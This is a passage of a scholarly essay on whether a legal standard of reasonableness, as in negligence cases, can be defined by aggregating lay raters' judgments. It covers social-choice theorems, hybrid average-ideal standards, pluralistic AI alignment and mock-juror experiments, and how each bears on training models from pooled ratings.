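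Now suppose rater A permits some act. Suppose also that everyone becomes stricter, until A permits only that act and each of the others permits only one act, a different one for each rater. This is always possible because each rater began with at least n permitted acts, so each has one that nobody else has taken. Everyone now condemns all the remaining acts, so the rule forbids them. The n acts that still have a supporter are in the same position as the nine acts in the table, so the rule must treat them alike. It cannot forbid them all, because it would then forbid everything, so it permits them all, including A's. When the raters return to their original, more tolerant opinions, the rule must still permit A's act, by responsiveness.

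The theorem depends on the condition that every rater permits at least n acts. Miller gives an example of a different rule that has all four properties but departs from unanimity when every rater permits exactly one act. In that case, it forbids any act with fewer supporters than some other act. If two raters permit only act 1 and the third permits only act 2, the rule forbids act 2 despite the third rater's support. But with twelve raters, the theorem applies as long as each permits at least twelve acts, and there are far more than twelve acceptable ways to run a shop.

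Unanimity is again the only rule left if responsiveness is replaced with independence, which means that the verdict on an act depends only on opinions about that act. This holds even when raters permit very few acts. Miller thinks the law has less reason to want independence, because opinions about one act may be relevant to another. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) reaches a similar result for groups that sort objects into categories. If a rule must treat people equally and meet several other conditions, the only one left is the rule that accepts any classification with at least one supporter.

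### The price of unanimity

A community that forbids only what everyone condemns will forbid very little. Suppose that each rater independently condemns a plainly careless act with probability 0.95. The probability that twelve raters all condemn it is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. For a hundred raters, it is about 0.6 percent. For 1,000 raters to have an even chance of all condemning the act, each would have to condemn it with probability 0.9993.

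Real raters are not independent. They share reasons and upbringings, so they will be unanimous more often than these figures indicate. But a large pool is bound to include people who misread the vignette or press the wrong button, and under a unanimity rule any one of them can acquit. On a jury, by contrast, the other eleven members can explain the evidence to someone who has misunderstood it.

Actual civil juries often need not be unanimous. California, where Ortega sued Kmart, lets nine of twelve jurors decide. If each juror independently condemns with probability 0.95, at least nine will condemn about 99.8 percent of the time. Miller's theorem implies that such a threshold could condemn every possible way of running a shop if opinions were scattered enough. Nobody would notice, because a jury sees only one shop, but Miller argues that the decisions would still be arbitrary. The problem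 would be easier to find in a trained model, because a researcher could test it on all nine acts in an afternoon.

Miller now calls his 2013 theorem a "near-impossibility result", because in a large and diverse community there would be almost nothing that everyone condemned. In *The Problem of Obscenity*, he even concludes that community standards "do not and cannot exist". A unanimity rule would favor negligent tug owners, since a single rater who saw no need for a radio would be enough to excuse every owner who went without one.

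Unanimity forbids almost nothing, but it is consistent and meets all of Miller's conditions. Miller and Perry conclude in their article on good faith that every definition of community standards is "either theoretically unsound or impractical", and unanimity is only impractical. The charge of illogic applies only to the other rules, and only if one accepts every condition. Kasher and Rubinstein recommend using theorems of this kind to find the condition one does not accept. They point out that nobody treats the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting as an argument for dictatorship, even though only a dictatorship meets the theorem's other conditions.

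### Acts that can be compared

Neutrality is the easiest condition to doubt. Miller justifies it for obscenity by saying that no court or commentator has found a plausible way to compare works objectively. The US Supreme Court ruled out the natural method of judging a work by its parts. Negligence is different because care often comes in degrees. For example, checking a milk aisle every 10 minutes is clearly more careful than checking it every 90.

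Suppose the nine acts are checks at intervals of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 minutes. Rater A permits gaps of up to 30 minutes, B up to 60 and C up to 90. A majority therefore permits only gaps of up to 60 minutes, which is a sensible standard. The raters disagree widely, but the earlier problem cannot arise because anyone who accepts a 60-minute gap also accepts shorter ones. Neutrality would require the rule to work equally well if 10 and 90 minutes were swapped in everyone's judgments. Rater A would then permit a 90-minute gap but forbid a 10-minute one, and a rule for real shops does not need to handle such judgments.

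Conduct can also go wrong in both directions, as driving can be too slow or too fast. Miller's later work deals with this case, and one of his examples can be restated in speeds. Rater A accepts anything between 10 and 60 miles per hour, B between 20 and 30, and C between 40 and 50. If the raters vote on each speed separately, a majority accepts 25 and 45 but rejects 35. Miller avoids this gap with what he calls an endpoint rule, which takes the p-th lowest of the raters' minimum speeds and the q-th highest of their maximum speeds. With p and q both equal to 1, the community accepts 10 to 60. With both equal to 2, which for three raters is the median at each end, it accepts 20 to 50.

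Miller proves that endpoint rules are the only ones that combine responsiveness and anonymity with two further properties. One is continuity, which means a small change in opinion cannot produce a large change in the standard. The other is a weaker form of neutrality that depends on the order of the acts but not on the distances between them. He suggests that AI developers could use such rules to decide, for instance, whether a model's answers lean too far to the political left or right, and he cites Rane's proposal as an example of using community standards to guide AI.

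Many negligence cases involve more than one variable, though, so the possible standards do not fall on a single line. Miller's example is a community that must decide both how fast people may drive and how much training they need, when more training might justify more speed. Similarly, a shop can make up for less frequent checks with a non-slip floor, and raters will disagree about how much the floor should count. Some options can still be ranked, since a non-slip floor with hourly checks is safer than a polished one with hourly checks. Full neutrality is therefore too strong even here. But Miller has no equivalent of the endpoint rules for cases with several variables and leaves the problem to later research.

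### When everything may be forbidden

Majority rule failed on the nine acts in the table because there was no act that every rater permitted. In many negligence cases there would be one. Hardly anyone would blame a shopkeeper who checked the aisle every five minutes, laid mats and closed it at the first spill. If all the raters permit that, majority rule can never forbid everything, however they judge less careful shops. The theorem does not apply to such a community, because Miller requires a rule to work for every combination of opinions that people could conceivably hold. He concedes a similar point about endpoint rules, which is that other rules may also satisfy his conditions if some opinions never occur in practice.

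In an emergency, there may be no act that everyone accepts. A driver who comes upon a fallen tree can brake, swerve left or swerve right. If only a third of the raters permit each option, the majority condemns him whatever he does, which is plainly unfair. It would be less unfair if he had been speeding. He might then have had no reasonable option left by the time he saw the tree, and the raters could condemn all three because he should have slowed down a minute earlier. So whether it is acceptable to forbid every option depends on how far back in time the list of options starts.

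Raters who help train a model often work from a much more artificial list. If they see four answers to a shopkeeper's question and all four are bad, they should condemn all four. Miller's restriction concerns every possible act, not a menu of four answers. His theorem also requires each of 1,000 raters to permit 1,000 answers, which is impossible if they see only four. Miller says that the theorem would have little relevance to Kasher and Rubinstein's problem, where there are only as many things to judge as there are people judging. The theorem becomes relevant again when the trained model writes its own answers, because the number of possible answers is then enormous.

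Developers also tend to use ratings for a different purpose, which is to train a model to produce answers that score highly. Some answer always has the highest score, so this procedure cannot reject everything. Kasher and Rubinstein describe a similar method, which accepts whoever has the most supporters, for their membership problem. Applied to acts, this method violates responsiveness. Suppose that rater A permits a shop to rely on mats, C permits it to rely on hourly checks, and B permits either. Mats and checks each have two supporters, so both are acceptable. If C then comes to accept mats as well, mats have three supporters and checks still have two. A shopkeeper who relies on checks is now negligent, although no rater's view of checks has changed.

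That would be an unjust way to decide who pays damages, but it is a sensible way to decide what to recommend, because a shopkeeper who asks for advice loses nothing by hearing the most widely accepted answer. A model could therefore use pooled ratings to give good advice about care and still have no consistent way to determine who was negligent.

Once raters can put acts in order, or agree on at least one that is safe, defining the standard from their judgments is no longer logically impossible, but the judgments still do not determine it on their own. Suppose 100 raters each state the highest speed they would accept on a certain road. With p equal to 1, Miller's conditions allow q to be any number from 1 to 100, so the limit could be the most tolerant rater's, the strictest rater's or anyone's in between. The raters could vote on q, but someone would then have to choose a rule for counting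 that vote. Miller and Perry are right that this choice needs a reason from outside the data, such as a view about how much dissent should excuse a driver, but they are wrong if they mean that the judgments therefore cannot define anything. Once someone has chosen q, the raters' answers fix the limit exactly, and the limit moves if the raters change their minds.

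## The intermediate views: correcting the judgments or keeping their range

Even if the choice of a standard needs a reason from outside the data, lay judgments might still supply most of the standard's content. Some theorists treat these judgments as evidence that a court or developer has to correct before using it. Others would keep the whole range of judgments and not require a single answer.

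### Tobia's case for a hybrid standard

Tobia defends the hybrid view as an account of what the law should do, as well as of how people think. He thinks that critics of the average draw too strong a conclusion. Westen is right that average conduct may not be right conduct, but this shows only that reasonableness is not purely statistical, and typical conduct could still count for something.

Part of the argument is historical. In 1873 Walter Bagehot wrote that public opinion in England was the opinion of "the bald-headed man at the back of the omnibus", whom he took to represent the ordinary mass of educated people. Edmund Yates, a novelist of the period, put a city clerk on the Clapham omnibus, among the sort of people who paid their bills and went to bed before morning. Tobia infers that the bus passenger was originally both typical and respectable. But he also suggests that the two qualities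 may just have happened to coincide in Victorian London, in which case the history is little help to a court when typical and respectable conduct differ.

In Tobia's experiments, people's estimates of a reasonable amount usually fell between their estimates of the average and the ideal. This supports a hybrid standard only if the legal meaning of a word should follow its ordinary meaning, or if a theory of reasonableness should fit how jurors apply the standard.

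Legal scholars also seem to want reasonableness to reflect both what is customary and what is good. Tobia and colleagues describe a survey of more than 600 American law professors on what should generally inform legal assessments of reasonableness. About 84 percent accepted or leaned toward what is ordinary or customary, 70 percent toward what is good, and 40 percent toward what is efficient. More than half favored both custom and goodness. The survey did not cover how to weigh the two against each other.

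Tobia's comparison of different areas of law is harder to dismiss. A purely statistical standard would excuse carelessness and racism wherever they were common, but a purely prescriptive one also gives odd results. In false-advertising cases, courts ask whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and most courts consider whether it misleads actual consumers. It would be strange to ask only who ought to be misled. Criminal law can reduce murder to manslaughter when the killer acted under reasonable provocation. An ideally virtuous person would never kill under provocation, so a strictly prescriptive standard would count no provocation as reasonable. Tobia argues that the defense makes sense only because ordinary people sometimes lose control.

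Tobia argues that a standard that admits both kinds of consideration has limits, though it may look too flexible to guide anyone. The hybrid standard matches the average and the ideal where they agree, and lies somewhere between them where they differ. This constrains the standard, but only weakly when the two are far apart.

### Three ways to combine the average and the ideal

Suppose shops check their milk aisles every 30 minutes on average, but the ideal would be every 10. Tobia describes three ways to derive a standard from these figures but doesn't choose among them.

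A corrected ideal starts from the ideal of 10 minutes and relaxes it in light of how people actually behave. Tobia thinks the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky probably holds this view, because Zipursky places due care between the highest degree of diligence and gross negligence. Relaxing the ideal by a flat 20 percent, which might turn 10 minutes into 12, would produce a moderate standard but not a hybrid one, because it would ignore what shops do. A developer who wanted to train a model on a corrected ideal would have to state the ideal or collect separate ratings of it, and would also need data on practice. If records showed that well-run shops could not keep to 10 minutes when the tills were busy, the developer might settle on 15.

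A corrected average keeps the 30-minute figure unless common practice seriously violates some norm. A shop that checks every 30 minutes is then normally not liable, even though it could do better. The developer needs data on common practice and a rule for when to override it. Judge Hand overrode common practice when he found the tugs without radios at fault, but he gave no formula for deciding when a whole trade has fallen too far behind.

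In a blended standard, the average and the ideal both count in every case. If A is the average and I is the ideal, the simplest version is

R = w × A + (1 − w) × I,

where R is the reasonable amount and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on common practice. With w at one half, R is 20 minutes. With w at one quarter, it is 15. Tobia does not fix the weight, and says that the reasonable amount need not be halfway. A developer could choose w or estimate it from ratings of what is reasonable, in which case the weight would itself come from pooled lay judgments. The formula also works only for matters of degree. A tug either has a working radio or does not, so a blend of the two would have to use some broader measure of prudence and a cut-off.

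A developer could not tell from ratings of reasonableness alone which version the raters had in mind. If the raters say 20 minutes, all three versions fit that answer, but they give different answers when practice changes. Suppose shops cut their staff, so that the average gap grows from 30 minutes to 60 while the ideal stays at 10. An equal blend moves from 20 minutes to 35, a corrected average moves to 60 unless the override applies, and a corrected ideal may hardly move. A model that had learned only "20 minutes" would have no basis for choosing among these answers.

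The developer also has to decide whether data on practice should reflect what people believe is common or what is actually common. Tobia points out that the two can differ, and that a theory of reasonableness must choose between them. If raters believe that shops check every 15 minutes when the true average is 30, an equal blend gives 12.5 minutes using their belief and 20 using the fact. A 12.5-minute standard fits what customers expect, but it holds shopkeepers to a figure based partly on a mistaken belief about what shops do.

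Averaging only people's ratings of the ideal would not produce a hybrid standard. In Tobia's example, a third of people think that the ideal refund period is four weeks, a third five and a third six. The average is five weeks, regardless of how long refund periods usually are. Tobia concedes that someone might defend such a standard as a way of accommodating different ideals, but he doubts that it explains how people judge what is reasonable.

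### Gardner on ordinary reasons

Gardner gives lay judgment a large role without making lay opinion the standard. He defines the reasonable person as the justified person, whose actions, beliefs and emotions rest on reasons that no other reasons defeat. He says that when judges invoke this figure, they leave the question to the juror, asking her to decide as she should if the law had no rule on the point.

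Gardner takes the case for doing this from Aristotle. Any rule simple enough to guide people will sometimes condemn conduct that was justified or permit conduct that was not. A rule requiring a check every 15 minutes would condemn a shopkeeper who missed one because he was helping a collapsed customer. Judges could add an exception for emergencies, but the exception would also be a rule, with the same weakness. So judges leave part of the decision to someone who can consider all the reasons directly.

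The juror weighs those reasons for herself. If she believes 40 minutes was too long, she should say so, even if she expects most of her neighbors to disagree. A thousand ratings are then a thousand attempts to answer the question, and all of them could be wrong. A developer who took this view would want the raters' reasons as well as their verdicts, because a verdict based on a bad reason is poor evidence of what was justified.

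Gardner does allow custom to settle some questions. Sometimes several rules are equally justified, and what matters is that everyone follows the same one. His example is how people communicate consent to sex. One rule might require words, while another might also accept nonverbal signs. If neither rule is better in itself, a juror can apply the one that people around her follow. Gardner expects some readers to object that one of the rules is plainly unjust, and says that this would suit his argument. If they are right, the question is no longer one of coordination, and custom cannot settle it. Ratings could therefore teach a model the standard in coordination cases, but the developer would need some other way to identify those cases.

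Replacing jurors with a single model would also mean applying the same learned generalizations in every case. Jurors generalize when they reason, but on Gardner's account their generalizations do not become law, and the next jury is free to reason differently. Judges use the reasonable person partly to avoid laying down a general rule, and a model that decided what was reasonable in every case would come close to laying one down.

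### Where the correction comes from

Some corrections require little moral theory. One is the correction for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened. A developer could reduce this bias by describing the shop's inspection schedule to raters without mentioning that anyone fell. The legal test justifies this correction because it compares the shopkeeper with a careful person who did not yet know about the accident. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) argues that if researchers successfully removed such biases from people's judgments, an intermediate, hybrid standard of reasonableness would remain.

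Other corrections require a view about how people ought to behave. In the cases about children's play, a consistency check would show that raters excuse boys and blame girls for similar risks, but not whether they should be more lenient with girls or stricter with boys. To settle that, someone has to decide how much risk a child may reasonably take.

The developer could ask the raters themselves what would be ideal. But prejudice can affect people's ideals as easily as their verdicts, and the developer would still have to choose a rule for combining conflicting ideals. If the developer or a court supplies the ideal instead, that part of the standard rests on the prescriptive view.

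The prescriptive view may also be able to account for the role of common practice. Its defenders can agree that common practice matters when there is a reason for it to matter, for instance because customers rely on it. Tobia's example of provocation is meant to show that practice matters even without such a reason, but Gardner's discussion of duress suggests a reply. A person who commits a crime under a grave threat may feel justified fear, and the law can excuse the crime without treating it as justified. Similarly, a killer's anger might be justified even though the killing was not.

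This reply weakens the example, but a juror still has to decide how much fear or anger is justified, and can hardly do so without knowing how people usually react. The hybrid view is therefore convincing about the evidence needed to judge reasonableness, but less so as a separate account of what makes conduct reasonable, because every version requires a prescriptive decision about how much common practice should count.

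### Keeping the range of answers

The second intermediate view began as a proposal about AI. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that training on pooled preferences treats differences between people as noise. They distinguish three forms of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build systems that can represent people with different values. The three forms are easiest to compare using the earlier example, in which 60 of 100 raters call a shop negligent for leaving its milk aisle unchecked for 40 minutes.

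Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers, so it would explain why many people consider 40 minutes too long and many others do not. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a small shopkeeper's or an elderly customer's. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so it would say "negligent" in about 60 percent of its responses.

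Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results but would be a bad way to decide cases, because the same customer's case could be decided differently from one day to the next. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs tight control, and that the model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Steerable pluralism avoids the randomness, but someone has to decide which perspectives to allow.

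Overton pluralism comes closest to the legal idea of reasonableness, but it relies on a definition of a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second criterion is the statistical view with a lower threshold, and the opinion that a tug needs no radio might well have met it in 1928. Sorensen and colleagues also allow developers to impose further restrictions, for safety or other reasons, but a developer who removed a popular opinion on those grounds would be correcting the judgments.

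*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) takes up this weakness. It argues that a model should not present or act on every preference people express, and it proposes replacing lists of viewpoints with an account of what people expect of one another in their social roles. For the milk aisle, that would mean asking what customers may expect of a shopkeeper and what he may expect of them. These expectations give the range more structure, but they can conflict too.

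Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of human opinion appears in models' answers. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and put 60 questions, many of them about politics or personal values, to eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Each participant wrote an opinion on three questions, rated how well every model's answer represented it, and voted on other participants' opinions. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a model's answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

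The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint on every question. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score only to 0.687. Scores also depend on how viewpoints are weighted. A question about gun control produced six viewpoints, one of which 61 percent of participants held. An answer that represented only that view and a mixed position with 5 percent support would score 0.33 if all viewpoints counted equally, but 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its supporters. Both scores measure whether people feel represented, including people with unreasonable views.

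Training may be able to widen the range of views a model gives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for teaching one small model to give several perspectives, which earlier researchers had done by combining several models. But a wide range can still be the wrong range for a particular dispute. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgments define success.

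### When someone needs one verdict

A judge must decide whether Ortega receives $47,200, even if there are several reasonable views about his fall. Software that schedules floor checks must likewise decide whether to send an employee to the aisle. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes the related point that because pluralistic approaches replace one disputed target with many, it becomes more important that an AI agent meet the structural requirements for acting coherently on any target.

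Sorensen and colleagues do describe a way to get from many judgments to one. A developer models each member of a jury separately and then combines their scores with what economists call a welfare function. If juror i gives an answer the score jᵢ, one family of such functions is

w(α) = [(1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where n is the number of jurors and α sets how much the lowest scores matter. At α = 0 the result is the mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.) Suppose three jurors give "check every 30 minutes" scores of 9, 9 and 1, and "check every 15 minutes" scores of 6, 6 and 5. The mean favors 30 minutes, by 6.3 to 5.7, but the lowest score favors 15 minutes, by 5 to 1. Modeling the jurors separately makes the choice of aggregation rule visible, but someone still has to make it.

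A better reply is that much conduct lies within a permitted range, and only the edge of that range needs a single answer. Gardner finds this structure in English administrative law, where judges overturn certain decisions by a public authority only if no reasonable authority could have made them. He reads this test as letting officials choose among several justified decisions, though some lawyers read it as giving them room to make mistakes. Similarly, a court need not decide whether it is better for a shopkeeper to check every 10 minutes or every 15 if both are reasonable.

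Suppose 100 raters each state the longest gap between checks that they would accept. All of them accept 15 minutes, half accept 45, and none accepts three hours. The scheduling software can avoid the dispute by scheduling a check every 15 minutes, though half the raters would consider some of those checks unnecessary. A court cannot avoid the dispute this way, because the shopkeeper has already acted. If he left the aisle unchecked for 45 minutes, the judge or jury has to decide whether that was too long. The claimant has to prove a breach, so a court could rule for the shopkeeper whenever opinion is evenly split. That would produce a verdict without settling the disagreement, but injured customers would lose every doubtful case.

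*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of requirements that an AI system must never violate, and allows Overton and steerable pluralism only for legitimate disagreements above that floor. It acknowledges that the floor would rule out many preferences people actually have. The floor would be easy to apply to a gap of three hours, which every rater rejects. For a gap of 45 minutes, on which the raters split evenly, whoever set the floor would have to take a side.

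## What people are judging when they call conduct reasonable

Anyone who corrects ratings, or keeps their whole range, assumes that the ratings are about reasonableness. But when raters call a 45-minute gap between floor checks unreasonable, one may mean that most shops check more often, and another that every shop should. If raters combine these two judgments differently from case to case, a model trained on their ratings may have no single standard to learn.

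### Estimates of the average, the ideal and the reasonable

Tobia ran three experiments with paid online participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. He took the method from Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who had found that what people consider a normal amount of something, such as daily hours of television, usually lies between what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

In Tobia's first experiment, 48 people estimated the reasonable amount of 20 things from Bear and Knobe's list, including calories eaten in a day and lies told in a week. He compared their mean answers with the averages and ideals Bear and Knobe's participants gave. In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions after instructions to imagine they were jurors. The example was Mike, who leaves an open can of lead paint by his garage, where a neighbor's dog eats some of it. Mike is liable only if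 he took less than the reasonable amount of care.

Few of those 20 quantities would come up in court. For the third experiment, Tobia wrote 13 that might, such as the delay before a criminal trial and the interest rate on a loan. He chose quantities for which he expected the average and the ideal to differ. He divided 217 people into four groups. The first estimated the average amounts, the second the ideal amounts, and the third the reasonable amounts. The fourth read the jury instructions and estimated the "legally reasonable" amounts.

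Most of the reasonable amounts fell between the average and the ideal. If "reasonable" simply meant "average", they should have fallen on both sides of the average, and if it meant "ideal", on both sides of the ideal. Tobia counts 17 of 20 between the two in the first experiment (16 by the means he prints), 18 of 20 in the second, and 11 of 13 in the third, both with and without the jury instructions. He took the chance rate to be one in three.

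Tobia also used regression, which estimates how well some numbers predict others. In the first experiment, the average and the ideal together accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the reasonable amounts, compared with 88 percent for the average alone and 87 percent for the ideal alone. All three figures are high partly because the quantities differ so much in size. People eat thousands of calories a day and their computers crash a few times a month, so almost any sensible estimate would track the reasonable amount fairly well. The improvement from using both predictors is better evidence for a hybrid, but it was not always large. For the 13 legal quantities without jury instructions, the ideal alone did almost as well as the two together, and the average's contribution did not meet his strict threshold for statistical significance. With jury instructions, both clearly contributed.

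Some of the answers could not be legal standards. Participants who had read the jury instructions put the legally reasonable amount of tax cheating at $247 on average, although the law allows none. That figure fell between their estimates of the ideal amount ($136) and the average amount ($605). The participants may have been judging how much cheating one should expect from people or tolerate, which is not the question a juror is supposed to answer.

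### The weight on common practice

The blended standard, R = w × A + (1 − w) × I, gives a way to compare these answers. Solving it for w, the weight on common practice, gives

w = (R − I) / (A − I).

In Tobia's summary, the average delay before a criminal trial is 17 weeks, the ideal is 7 and the legally reasonable delay is 10, so w is 3/10, or 0.3. For the time a customer has to return a product, the average is 4 weeks, the ideal is 6 and the reasonable time is 5, so w is 0.5. With the unrounded means, these weights become 0.26 and 0.60. The table gives the unrounded means for these two quantities and three more of Tobia's, with the implied weights in brackets.

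| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 (0.40) | 9.6 (0.26) |
| Weeks to return a product | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 (0.08) | 4.5 (0.60) |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighborhood | 29.9 | 10.5 | 16.1 (0.29) | 13.2 (0.14) |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 (0.41) | 30.9 (0.61) |
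| Percent of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 12.8 | 22.2 | 31.6 (−1.00) | 18.5 (0.39) |

The negative weight in the last row means that the reasonable amount lay beyond the ideal, so it cannot be a blend of the average and the ideal. For the 11 legally reasonable amounts that fell between the average and the ideal, the weights range from 0.14 for loud events to 0.61 for a landlord's notice. Chance explains some of this spread. Each group had only about 54 people, and when the average and the ideal are about two weeks apart, a small error in any of the means changes the weight substantially.

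If much of the spread is real, though, no single formula learned from these answers will work for every kind of case. Applying the weight of 0.60 from product returns to criminal trials would predict a reasonable delay of 13 weeks, but participants said 9.6. With enough examples, a large model could learn a different weight for each kind of case. For a kind of case it had never seen, it would need to have learned why the weights differ, which Tobia's experiments don't explain.

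The weights may not describe how any individual thinks, either. Suppose that 30 of 100 people equate the reasonable delay with the average one and answer 17 weeks, while the other 70 equate it with the ideal and answer 7. Their mean is 10 weeks and w is 0.3, although nobody combined the average with the ideal. The mean would be the same if all 100 people had weighed custom against the ideal and settled on 10 weeks. A developer would find two rival standards in the first group and one shared standard in the second. Tobia's comparison of group means cannot distinguish these cases, because each participant estimated only one kind of amount. Asking everyone for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts would help, though people who have just named the first two may feel they should pick something in between for the third.

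Tobia and colleagues have since extended this research to ten countries. But estimating an amount differs from the jurors' task of deciding whether a particular defendant was careless.

### Mock jurors and the hay dryer

In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) asked participants, also from Mechanical Turk, to give verdicts as jurors in short negligence cases. In one case, an update of *Vaughan v. Menlove*, Menlove Farms consults experts and decides not to buy hay-drying equipment. Its moist hay catches fire, and the fire destroys several of Vincent Vaughan's barns. Going without the equipment raised the risk of such a fire by 1 percent, and a fire was expected to cause $5 million in damage, so the equipment would have saved $50,000 in expected harm. Some participants read that the equipment cost $25,000 and others that it cost $75,000. They also read that either 90 percent or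 10 percent of companies in the same position would have bought it.

In the first experiment, 99 people each judged four such cases, one for every combination of cost and commonness, with Delaware's standard jury instruction on negligence displayed. They gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger merged the two answers into what he calls a 21-point scale, where a high score means a confident verdict of negligence. Because 90 and 10 percent differ more sharply than $75,000 and $25,000, he ran a second experiment, with 111 people, in which the hay dryer cost either $5,555 or $450,000.

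| Mean negligence rating when the precaution was | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Common (90 percent would take it) | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Rare (10 percent would take it) | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Worth its cost | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| Not worth its cost | 12.2 | 13.7 |

Whether the precaution was common changed the ratings by about 5 points in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Whether it was worth its cost changed them by 1.1 points in the first experiment, which could easily be chance, and by almost nothing in the second. As Jaeger says, such a result cannot prove that costs never matter. The 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from his published test statistics include effects of up to about 2.6 points in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second. Any effect of costs in these cases was therefore probably small, even though the vignettes included the completed Hand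 formula arithmetic.

Participants may have treated common conduct as evidence of what is reasonable, rather than equating the two. A juror who hears that nine farms in ten would buy a hay dryer may conclude that hay dryers are worth having. Jaeger's participants already knew the costs and benefits, so they had less reason to draw such conclusions from what other farms did. But people may well trust the judgment of other farmers more than a calculation of expected losses. A case in which a whole trade is plainly behind the times, like the tugs without radios, would better test whether people treat custom as evidence or as the standard.

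Custom was not decisive. Across all four of Jaeger's experiments, participants found the defendant negligent in 77 percent of cases when the precaution was common and in about half when it was rare. In the first experiment, 42 percent found negligence even when the precaution was both rare and too expensive to be worth taking. Jaeger suspects that some of these participants were weighing other considerations and that others were applying something closer to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. A rater who held careful people liable would be using a different legal test from the one a developer wanted to teach.

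### How common is common enough

Jaeger then left out the costs and told participants that 0, 10, 25, 50 or 90 percent of others would have avoided the accident. Verdicts of negligence should jump at around 50 percent if people compare the defendant with an average person, and at around 10 percent if they compare the defendant with the most careful people. He found no obvious jump at either point. Among 60 people who judged companies, the mean rating rose from 10.9 at 0 percent to 12.0 at 25 percent and 15.8 at 90 percent. Among 53 people who judged individuals, the mean ratings at the same percentages were 6.6, 9.0 and 13.7.

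A fairly steady rise like this could mean that each person treats commonness as a matter of degree or, as Jaeger points out, that people hold competing standards and the average falls between them. He looked for individual standards in the pattern of each person's verdicts, but most people fitted none of the patterns he had defined. In the first experiment, 19 of the 99 participants always followed custom, 5 always followed cost, and 75 did neither. In the last, 18 of the 53 seemed to compare the defendant with an average person, up from 5 of the 60 in the experiment before it. Each percentage came with a different story, so the verdicts are a rough guide to anyone's standard. A participant with a firm threshold would look inconsistent if she also thought that missing a tornado siren was worse than braking late for a deer.

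The type of defendant seems to matter too. Participants found companies negligent in 64 percent of cases and individuals in 43 percent, although the law applies the same standard to both. People may expect more of companies. They may also be more forgiving of lapses than of deliberate decisions, and the companies had all made considered decisions about safety, while most of the individuals had failed to see, hear, remember or react in time. Jaeger had not set out to test either explanation, and his data cannot separate them because the type of defendant and the type of conduct varied together. He tentatively suggests that the law should be stricter about deliberate decisions than about slow reactions. For a developer, ratings of companies may therefore be a poor guide to how the same raters would judge a driver.

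Legal academics share some of the participants' doubts about efficiency. In the survey of law professors that Tobia and colleagues describe, custom drew about twice as much support as efficiency. That survey is reported in Martínez and Tobia (2023), *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*. They emailed professors at 50 highly ranked American law schools, of whom 555 responded, and recruited another 112 through a public link. On each question, professors could accept an answer, lean toward it, lean against it or reject it, and they could accept several answers at once. Some of the participants may have applied strict liability, and Martínez and Tobia report that roughly 20 percent of professors endorse it as the default rule for accidents.

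In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg cite this survey and Jaeger's article as evidence that people think of reasonableness more in terms of what others tend to do than what maximizes welfare. Only Jaeger's article is direct evidence about lay judgment, because the professors in the survey were saying what the law should consider.

### The word in ordinary writing

Participants in an experiment respond to what the researcher shows them. In *The meaning of ‘reasonable’*, Baumgartner and Kneer (2023) studied how people use the word outside experiments. They collected Reddit comments in which "and" joins two adjectives, as in "a reasonable and careful driver". People usually join adjectives of similar tone, so the adjectives paired with a word are a clue to whether it expresses approval or only describes.

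The researchers trained a computer program on adjectives already sorted into classes in earlier research. Evaluative words, such as "good" and "cruel", express approval or disapproval as part of their meaning, while descriptive words, such as "wooden" and "yellow", do not. Value-associated words, such as "rainy", describe something that people often like or dislike, but the attitude depends on the situation. Rain spoils a day at the beach but pleases a farmer in a drought. The program then classified each use of "reasonable" and of several words that appear beside it in jury instructions and legal theory.

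| Word | Evaluative | Value-associated | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 53% | 30% | 17% |
| Careful | 30% | 47% | 23% |
| Prudent | 18% | 7% | 74% |
| Ordinary | 14% | 2% | 84% |
| Average | 8% | 9% | 84% |

Baumgartner and Kneer conclude that people mostly use "reasonable" as an evaluative word. They take this to support the prescriptive view and challenge the hybrid view, which they read as predicting mainly value-associated uses.

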